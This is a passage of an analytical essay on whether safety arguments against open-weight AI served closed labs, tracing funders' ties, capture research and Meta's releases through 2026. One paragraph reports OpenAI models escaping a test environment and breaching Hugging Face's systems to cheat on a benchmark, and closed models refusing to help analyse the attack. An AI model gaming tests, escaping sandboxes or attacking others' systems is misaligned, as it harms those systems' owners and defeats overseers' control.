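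The grant announcement describes an earlier disagreement between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI that bears on the dispute over open weights. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it stressed the importance of distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but that institutions might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since written that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements".

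Open Philanthropy therefore had doubts about openness in 2017, six years before the first LLaMA, when OpenAI, the lab it was funding, publicly favored openness. This counts against the idea that OpenAI persuaded its donor to fear open models in order to protect a product, as does the fact that OpenAI had no comparable product at the time. The evidence is not conclusive, because two OpenAI researchers were advising Open Philanthropy and may have contributed to its doubts. If so, they were departing from their employer's launch message.

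### The stakes in Anthropic and Meta

Moskovitz also had a direct financial interest in a closed lab. He invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, a $124 million round announced in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, led the round. Unlike the grant to OpenAI, these were investments, so both men stood to profit if Anthropic did well.

Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Facebook, however, and in 2023 Meta was worth well over a hundred times as much as Anthropic. On the face of it, his tie to Meta would favour the company. Linch, the grantmaker, had assumed that it would, and planned to attend Elmore's protest partly to counteract such a bias.

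But a ban on publishing weights mattered more to Anthropic than to Meta, whatever their relative sizes. Meta made its money from advertising, which a ban would hardly have affected. Anthropic's whole business was selling access to its models, and open-weight models were a free substitute. A ban could therefore have raised the value of Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic by a large percentage while barely changing the value of Meta. His wealth from Facebook shows that he was not simply an investor in closed labs, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

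Tallinn's conduct comes closer to a real test. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic would have been among the labs required to stop, so he was publicly asking for a limit on a company he partly owned. According to Matsakis, Open Philanthropy had also funded some of the institute's work.

This is good evidence that Tallinn's fears were sincere, but a short pause might also have helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI already had GPT-4, and the letter would have let its competitors keep working until they reached the same level. A permanent ban would have been much worse for an investor in Anthropic, since the company could never have sold anything better than GPT-4.

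### People with more than one role

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had the most publicized conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which sold tools for testing the safety of AI models. While his group was promoting SB 1047 in 2024, critics pointed out that the bill would increase demand for such tools. Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares, which a sympathetic writer valued at about $20 million. His admirers took this as proof that nobody could buy him, while his critics replied that he had acted only after others raised the problem.

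Both may be right, but the shares have little to do with the charge that safety arguments protect closed labs. Gray Swan's natural customers were AI developers, so Hendrycks would have profited from a rule that made the labs spend more money. That would have made him a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, but one with an interest in the testing business rather than in the closed labs.

Hendrycks's work for Elon Musk's company xAI is more relevant. xAI named him as an adviser when it launched in July 2023, a month after his group, the Center for AI Safety, sent its licensing proposal to the government. As a new lab trying to catch up with OpenAI, xAI would not obviously have gained from licences, and it published the weights of its first model in March 2024. Even so, the Center was no longer fully independent of the companies it wanted regulated.

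Some of Meta's other critics had worked for its competitors. Jeffrey Ladish, who warned about phishing after the LLaMA leak, had worked on security at Anthropic. Tristan Harris had been a design ethicist at Google before he became known for attacking its methods. These ties are a reason to check what the two men said, but not every such tie suggests bias toward a former employer, because people who leave a company often know its faults best.

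| Tie | What is known | Who might benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Facebook | He co-founded it, and it was the main source of his wealth | Meta |
| Open Philanthropy and OpenAI | A grant of $30 million in 2017, with a board seat and no shares | OpenAI, through approval and friendship |
| Moskovitz, Tallinn and Anthropic | Both invested in 2021 | Anthropic |
| Karnofsky and the Amodeis | Shared a house with one and was engaged to the other | OpenAI at first, later Anthropic |
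| Blumenthal's fellow | Came to Congress directly from OpenAI | OpenAI, if the fellow was still loyal to it |
| Hendrycks and Gray Swan | Gave up his shares in 2024 | Companies that sell safety tests |
| Hendrycks and xAI | An adviser from July 2023 | xAI |

### How insiders described their dependence

People inside the AI safety movement made the dependence version of the charge most forcefully. In her interview with The Inside View in early 2024, Elmore asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives going to the same parties and dating one another, and said AI safety was like that. When AI risk sounded crazy to politicians, the only way to work on it was to influence the people building AI, so friendships with the labs made sense. By 2024 the public had begun to take the danger seriously, and was confused to find the people warning about it so close to the companies.

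Elmore thought that OpenAI had "captured the people who cared about" safety and brought them onto its side. In her account, they had come to believe that the way to make AI safe was to build more capable models and then test them for dangerous abilities. She thought this belief was very convenient for the companies, because it made safety research a form of product development. She admitted that she was not an expert on the question.

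Other groups also put pressure on her. People told her privately that confronting the labs would hurt some other organisation that needed to stay on good terms with them. They often did not disagree with her about the danger. If her account is accurate, these organisations kept quiet because they thought they could do more good with access to the labs than without it, and nobody had to bribe them or change their minds.

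People also had career reasons to be careful. In a comment on Elmore's announcement of the Meta protest, Linch explained that he had less to lose by attending because he was less likely than most people in his position to seek work at an AI company or in AI policy. He seems to have expected that protesting against Meta alone could hurt someone's job prospects across the industry.

The commenter Prometheus suspected more specifically that effective altruists had singled out Meta and spared the labs with ties to their movement. Prometheus repeated the advice of Connor Leahy, another campaigner on AI risk, to "watch the hands, not the mouth."

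Elmore and Prometheus described different effects. Elmore's theory explains why so few people in AI safety would protest against OpenAI, but not why anyone would protest against Meta, since people can stay friendly with one company without attacking another. Prometheus's theory predicts the target but fits Elmore badly. She chose Meta, but she also thought OpenAI had captured her friends, and she soon led a protest at OpenAI.

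The dependence version works better as an explanation of what people asked for. Someone who had absorbed the labs' view of safety would probably propose tests and licences, which let development continue, while someone who had not might ask for a halt. Blumenthal, Hawley and the Center for AI Safety favoured licences and Elmore favoured a pause, which fits that prediction. But the same pattern would appear if licensing were just the more moderate policy and attracted people who wanted to be taken seriously in Washington.

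### What research on capture has found

Wei and colleagues, like Carpenter and Moss, use the term "capture" only when a policy goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. They interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and other nonprofits in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone working for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

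Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the companies' influence. The interviewees mainly feared regulation that was too weak or absent. The use of AI policy by companies against their competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews, although Wei and colleagues point out that this is what most people in AI mean by regulatory capture.

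Two of those three interviews gave reasons to doubt that regulatory capture was happening. One expert said that AI developers were not yet trying to protect their markets through regulation because they had not commercialised their products. This was a weak reason even then. A news item in Lazzaro's newsletter put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $1.3 billion in October 2023.

The other expert said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. That is a good answer to the fear that licences would keep out start-ups, since few could afford to compete anyway. But it does not apply to Meta, because high training costs do not protect closed labs from a company that is rich enough to pay for the training and give the model away.

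A former congressional staff member described a motive closer to the alliance version. Large companies, in this account, may want the law to require what they already do, because it costs them little and forces their competitors to match it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the same tactic, in which firms present their own practices as responsible technology, knowing that rivals with fewer resources or different systems will struggle to comply. Keeping weights secure is one such practice, since the closed labs already did it to protect their business and a developer that releases its weights cannot do it.

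Other research suggests that companies more often use their influence to prevent rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that it is against the national interest. Mark Zuckerberg had used the national interest argument to defend open models at the Senate forum. Birhane and colleagues could count only what journalists had noticed, and they do not claim to measure how much capture there is.

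Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety techniques, including methods for aligning AI with human intentions, as a form of legal influence against oversight. A company can truthfully say that it takes safety seriously and cite this as a reason it needs no regulator. Safety would then be a pretext for weaker rules, the reverse of what Andreessen alleged.

Researchers also have ties. Wei and colleagues did their study at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, with money from RAND's donors. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million to spend as its president chose. That gift came after the study and does not show who funded the research, but a reader who distrusts Open Philanthropy might discount the study's finding that companies want too little regulation. Birhane and colleagues work in a different tradition, more concerned with rights and corporate power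 than with catastrophe, and their results point in the same direction.

Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some who make the capture charge, particularly companies that stand to gain from it. Their examples include Andreessen and Meta's Yann LeCun. Andreessen's seat on Meta's board is as good a reason to examine what he says as Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is to examine what his grantees say.

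### What would prove coordination

The pretext version fits this evidence poorly, because it requires critics who do not believe what they say or who knowingly speak for a closed lab. The Center for AI Safety's largest known donor was a co-founder of Facebook, and the group later backed a bill that OpenAI opposed. Elmore accused OpenAI of capturing her own movement. Supporting the pretext version would take evidence such as a hidden payment from a lab, instructions about which company to attack, or private messages in which campaigners admitted that they did not believe in the danger.

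Independence is much weaker evidence against the alliance version, because Yandle's Baptists were independent of the bootleggers too. The R Street Institute uses his terms this way when it calls AI safety advocates the "Baptists". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt" process. If a campaigner with no ties to any lab persuades Congress to require that developers keep their weights secure, OpenAI gains just as much as if it had paid for the campaign.

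One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described how a company could help such a campaign without corrupting anyone, by backing people whose sincere views already suit it. The company might invite a sympathetic academic to join an advisory board, fund a professorship or start a partnership with a university. The academic's opinions stay the same, but more people hear them. A critic's sincerity therefore does not rule out that the industry contributed to the critic's success.

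Companies that profit from a rule have captured the regulator only if they helped bring the rule about. If independent campaigners had won a ban on open weights without the closed labs' involvement, the labs would have profited without capturing the regulator. Proving an alliance between the two would require evidence that a closed lab pushed for the particular clauses that open developers could not meet.

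The best place to look for evidence of regulatory capture would be private lobbying, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation more warmly in public than in private. It would be strong evidence if a lab praised open source publicly while privately asking officials for a duty to recall models, passed a draft clause to a campaign group, or withdrew its support for a bill once legislators exempted open weights. The best-known case of OpenAI's private lobbying, which became public in June 2023, dates from 2022, when the company tried to weaken the European Union's planned rules for general-purpose models like its own. This is a kind of industry influence, but weaker rules would have left Meta freer as well.

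Testing the dependence version requires cases where a person's ties and stated fears conflict. In one, Tallinn signed the pause letter, which suggests that his fears counted for more than his shares. In another, organisations asked Elmore not to upset the labs, and their ties seem to have mattered more. Neither case involved a decision about open weights, where fear of the technology and loyalty to a closed lab would lead to the same demand.

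Later political spending made the two interests easier to tell apart. Birhane and colleagues describe a new super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, which pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the AI industry. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. Andreessen had accused the big AI companies two years earlier of wanting a cartel protected from open source, but his firm was now funding the same campaign against regulation as Brockman.

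## What became of Meta's open releases, 2024 to 2026

Meta's critics, whoever paid them, did not stop its open releases in the short run. In the two years after the letter, the forum and the street protest, Meta released larger and better open models than the ones the critics had objected to. It did not start withholding its best model until 2026.

### From Llama 3 to Llama 4

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July, and its largest version had 405 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the largest earlier Llama model. On 5 April 2025 Meta released two versions of Llama 4, Scout and Maverick. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Meta also announced a third version, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters, but did not publish its weights.

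The training compute figures in the table are estimates based on the rule applied earlier to the 2023 licensing proposals, six operations per parameter per token. For Llama 4, only the parameters active for each token are counted.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
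| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion (17 billion active) | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion (17 billion active) | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |

Every model in the table was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which the Center for AI Safety had offered as an example threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B used about 380 times that amount. It scored 87.3% on MMLU, slightly higher than the score OpenAI had published for GPT-4. Meta was therefore giving away a comparable model sixteen months after GPT-4 came out, which the Center for AI Policy had hoped to prevent. No American law blocked the release, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's bill on large models, in September 2024.

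Llama 4 also exposed a weakness in compute thresholds. Maverick was stronger than Scout but took about half as much compute to train, partly because Meta trained it to imitate the much larger Behemoth. This technique, called distillation, lets a developer transfer some of a larger model's abilities to a model trained with less compute. A regulator who counted only the compute used to train Maverick itself would have ranked it below the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

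Meta's testing improved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its technical paper of July 2024, describes a study in which small teams planned fictitious chemical or biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with the internet and Llama 3. Experts who scored the plans found no significant benefit from the model. Nobody had produced such a comparison when Tristan Harris and Mark Zuckerberg argued about anthrax. Meta was still evaluating its own product, but Blumenthal and Hawley could no longer have complained that it published no serious assessment of misuse.

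### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Zuckerberg published his fullest defence of the policy, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day Llama 3.1 came out. He compared Llama to Linux, which displaced the closed versions of Unix sold by large companies. He argued that developers wanted to adapt models to their own needs, keep their data private, pay less and avoid depending on a supplier who could change the terms.

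Zuckerberg acknowledged that releasing the models openly served Meta's interests. Apple's control of the iPhone had long limited what Meta could offer there, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta also did not sell access to its models, so giving Llama away cost it no revenue. These were sensible reasons for openness in 2024, but they did not guarantee that Meta would stay open if it ever had models to sell.

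On safety, Zuckerberg distinguished accidents from deliberate misuse. He thought openness would reduce accidents because more people could examine the models. As for deliberate misuse, he argued that large institutions would have more computing power than criminals and could use the same models to keep small bad actors in check. That may work against spam or hacking, where a defender with better machines can find and fix flaws first. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, because defenders with more computing power would still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. He also rejected the idea that closed models would keep the technology from China. The weights fit on a thumb drive, he wrote, and American technology companies were not secure enough to stop a foreign state from stealing them.

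### The government's advice to wait

A week later, the US government took a position closer to Zuckerberg's than to his critics'. President Biden's executive order had asked NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that had earlier collected advice on AI accountability, to study models with widely available weights. Its report of 30 July 2024 found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

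NTIA reached this position by considering marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. By that standard, an answer Llama 2 gave about anthrax matters only if it helped more than the internet did. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence on the most capable open models, compare it with predetermined indicators of danger, and restrict access if the evidence warranted it. It did not call for withdrawing Llama 3.1, released a week earlier, or delaying its successor.

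Policy towards open weights became friendlier after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left developers to decide whether to publish weights.

### Meta closes its best model

By then Zuckerberg was having doubts about open releases. In a letter of 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* (Bellan, 2025) described this as a shift in how Meta planned to release its work, and *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) suggested that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

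Headlines made this principle seem newer than it was. Zuckerberg had told the Senate forum in September 2023 that Meta would reconsider open releases if AI came close to superintelligence, and he said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would not open a model if doing so seemed irresponsible. In 2025 he began to describe superintelligence as something Meta was about to build.

Meta's reorganised laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

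He kept the promise in August with Muse Glimmer, a model distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. The weights came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). By then Meta had released three newer models.

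| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Not published |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Published under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Not published at launch, and Meta would not say whether they would be |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Not published |
| Muse Spark Open (Muse Spark 1.2) | 15 October | Published under Meta's own licence, with limits on commercial use |

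The entry for Muse Spark 1.3 comes from *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the two Wonder models as the company's most capable.

Muse Spark Open was still far more powerful than any model the protesters had objected to. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 of those 1,024 gigabytes. In March 2023, running the largest LLaMA at home had meant compressing its weights to about 33 gigabytes.

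### Safety, competition and cost

Meta has given safety as one reason for holding back its strongest models. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, said in October that Meta usually does not open them "for reasons of both safety and capability" (translated from the Chinese version of his remarks in Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源*, 2026). He added that Meta intended to keep publishing good models. By "capability" he may have meant that stronger models are more dangerous, or that Meta has a commercial reason not to give away its lead.

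Meta now has a commercial reason to keep its weights closed. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for open release depended on Meta not selling access to its models, but customers now reach Muse Wonder through Meta's API and through Muse Code, a coding service with paid subscriptions. Free weights would compete with both. On Stigler's theory, Meta now has some of the interest in closed models that its defenders once attributed to OpenAI.

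The order of the releases doesn't show which reason mattered more. Meta promised the weights of its best model in August and delivered them in October, when that model was no longer its best. A company protecting its sales would do this, because an old model loses most of its commercial value once a successor arrives. But a cautious company might also wait, and Meta said it had given the open version additional safety training. As with earlier open models, users could remove that safety training by training the model further, and Meta's announcement recommended tools for further training.

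Competition and cost explain Meta's return to open weights better than they explain its retreat from them. Nolan thought Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to set itself apart from companies that keep their best systems closed. Zuckerberg presented American open models as the answer to Chinese ones and asked Washington to remove obstacles to the American models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* cited customers' rising bills for running AI and their desire for more control over their models.

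European law may have helped too. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, connected the release with the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The connection is doubtful for Muse Spark Open, because its licence restricts commercial use and a model of its size may count as a systemic risk. The exemption better explains the release of Glimmer, which is small and freely licensed. It also makes European rules lighter for open developers than for closed ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the alliance version of the capture charge were true.

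Nobody in these accounts credits the campaigners of 2023. Nolan points to competitors and Kitson partly to the EU, and neither mentions the senators, nonprofits or protesters. The timing also makes a direct effect less likely. Meta published its best models throughout 2024, when the criticism was fresh, and closed its best model two and a half years after Holly Elmore's protest, when it had new reasons of its own to do so.

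It is easier to argue that the pressure affected Meta indirectly. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised governments that they would publish rules for handling severe risks. Meta published its first set, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. Under it, Meta would not release a model that greatly helped someone towards causing a catastrophe unless it could reduce the risk, and would stop development in the worst cases. The framework was the first systematic answer to Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had asked in June 2023 which models Meta would keep from the public. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a more rigorous version in April. The senators and campaigners had helped make such questions normal, but so had many other people, and Meta had made its promise to governments.

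The new procedure still left Meta to decide whether to release a model. Harris had complained in 2023 that Meta decided for the whole world what was safe. In October, Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the company's own thresholds for release and that a full evaluation report would be available "soon". Outsiders could read a model card when the weights came out, but they would get the full report only after it was too late to take the weights back.

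### The open letter of July 2026

After Meta closed Muse Spark and before it opened Glimmer, the argument over open weights resumed in Washington. Chinese companies already made the best open-weight models, and in mid-July one of them, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the leading products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reports that the release unsettled investors and led policymakers to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI. A week later, on 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

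The signatories argued that open models let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They said competition among many developers would spread the gains, and customers who held the weights could not be locked in to one supplier. They conceded the main point of the 2023 protest, that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibition, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They asked the government to pay for shared computing and data and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

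Both sides could cite an incident from that month. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so the company used open models on its own machines. This supports the claim that defenders need open weights. But the attack also showed how much damage a capable model can do, and people who download such a model can run it without a company monitoring its use.

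The first 25 names on NVIDIA's copy of the letter include Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz. Most had an obvious stake in open models. NVIDIA sells the chips these models run on, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described them as the closed-model leaders who would gain most from a crackdown.

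Within three days that description fitted only Anthropic among the absentees. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, Axios reported. The copy of NVIDIA's letter on Microsoft's website lists both, along with Amazon but not Anthropic, and puts the total at more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The longer list also includes EleutherAI, Together AI and Lightning AI, whose leaders had commented on the LLaMA leak or criticised the senators' letter in 2023.

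OpenAI's signature is evidence against the idea that every closed lab wanted open weights suppressed, but signing required little of the company. The letter did not commit any signatory to publishing anything, and OpenAI already offered some open models beside its closed ones. Refusing would also have annoyed Microsoft and NVIDIA, two companies it depended on. Fortune (2026) asked whether the big AI companies' support was genuine. A public letter is not enough to tell, because it does not show what a lab asks for in private.

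NTIA's 2024 advice not to restrict open weights was now under more pressure than at any time since its publication. Some officials wanted to keep American businesses from using Chinese open models, while the White House adviser David Sacks publicly championed open weights. TechCentral.ie reported in October that federal agencies could no longer use AI from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. That restricted the government's own use but left American developers free to publish weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open that same month, and the only condition it described for the release was its own framework. American open models therefore remained unrestricted in practice, as NTIA had advised, although the government was paying more attention to testing than it had in 2024.

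### Anthropic's statement

Anthropic's refusal to sign revived the capture charge in a narrower form. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that the lab wanted to shield its business from competition. In a 27 July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

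His reasons were practical. He feared two things, an authoritarian state with more powerful AI than America's and the use of AI in cyber or biological attacks. A rule against American firms using Chinese models would prevent neither, because a hostile army does not need American customers and terrorists are seldom legitimate businesses. Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, he acknowledged, but that had never been his goal. He proposed three other measures:

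- tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with action against smuggling;
- action against distillation on an industrial scale, by which Chinese companies train on the output of American models;
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker ones exempt.

Amodei also disputed the hope in Zuckerberg's letter that large institutions could hold small attackers in check. He thought a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even if all went well. He wanted tests to settle the question.

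Yandle advises reading the details, which are less neutral than the headline. Distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up with a closed lab, so action against it would protect Anthropic's investment whether or not it helped national security. The testing rule's effect on open models depends on how regulators would set the pass mark, since these models would have to be safe even after strangers had removed their safeguards. Amodei wrote that testing should show whether the extra risk of open models can be reduced, and mentioned research that might help. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found the statement ambiguous. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he noted that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so a policy of supporting only harmless ones could soon exclude the best of them.

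Even so, Amodei rejected the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. His position was close to what he had told the Senate in 2023, when he called the risks of existing open models limited and asked for tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both sold access to closed models and were preparing to sell shares to the public, so their business model alone cannot explain why only one of them signed the letter.

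### Where the safety groups stood

No company was openly leading the case against open weights, so some supporters of the letter suspected that the AI safety movement was behind it. Alexander, who belongs to the movement, thought this guess was reasonable but wrong. He wrote in August that most safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that campaigned mainly on open weights. A few, he said, had proposed policies that would end open weights, but they treated this as collateral damage. He admitted that he might not be up to date and asked readers to correct him.

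He was neutral himself because he expected that if criminals used open models for hacking or a crude biological attack, the first serious harm would be limited, serving as a warning, and governments would respond at once. A superintelligent AI planning to take over would give no such warning. He recognised that his prediction was weakest for biology, because attacks are so rare and AI improves so quickly that a very large attack might come without a small one first.

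What the groups have asked for recently mostly fits his description. When Zuckerberg published his August essay praising open models, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called for "a pause on advanced AI development" (Fortune, 2026), which would stop Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Meta, rather than for an end to Meta's open releases. The July march in San Francisco that PauseAI's supporters joined had left Meta out, and the Center for AI Policy had narrowed its last model law to the richest developers. It is hard to confirm from outside that a group is quietly neutral, though, because a group with no position publishes nothing on the subject. Neutrality is also a change from 2023, when Elmore's first protest was entirely about open weights.

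More than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published four days after the open-weights letter (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Some people in the labs and some campaigners now wanted similar things on slowing down, but such a policy would affect the labs first.

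Critics who alleged regulatory capture in 2023 had placed closed labs and safety groups on the same side against open weights. In the summer of 2026, the two largest closed labs publicly endorsed open weights, most safety groups were focused on something else, and the officials who wanted restrictions were worried about China. Yandle's theory can fit this, since it does not require the Baptists to be safety campaigners. If Anthropic was a bootlegger that summer, its most likely allies were officials who favoured chip controls and action against distillation for national security reasons.

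These positions are poor evidence of what the companies wanted three years earlier. In 2023, OpenAI had no recent open language model to sell its services around, and Meta had no closed one to protect. Both companies' views on openness changed as their products changed. Elmore and the Future of Life Institute kept asking for a pause, which no lab stood to profit from for long.
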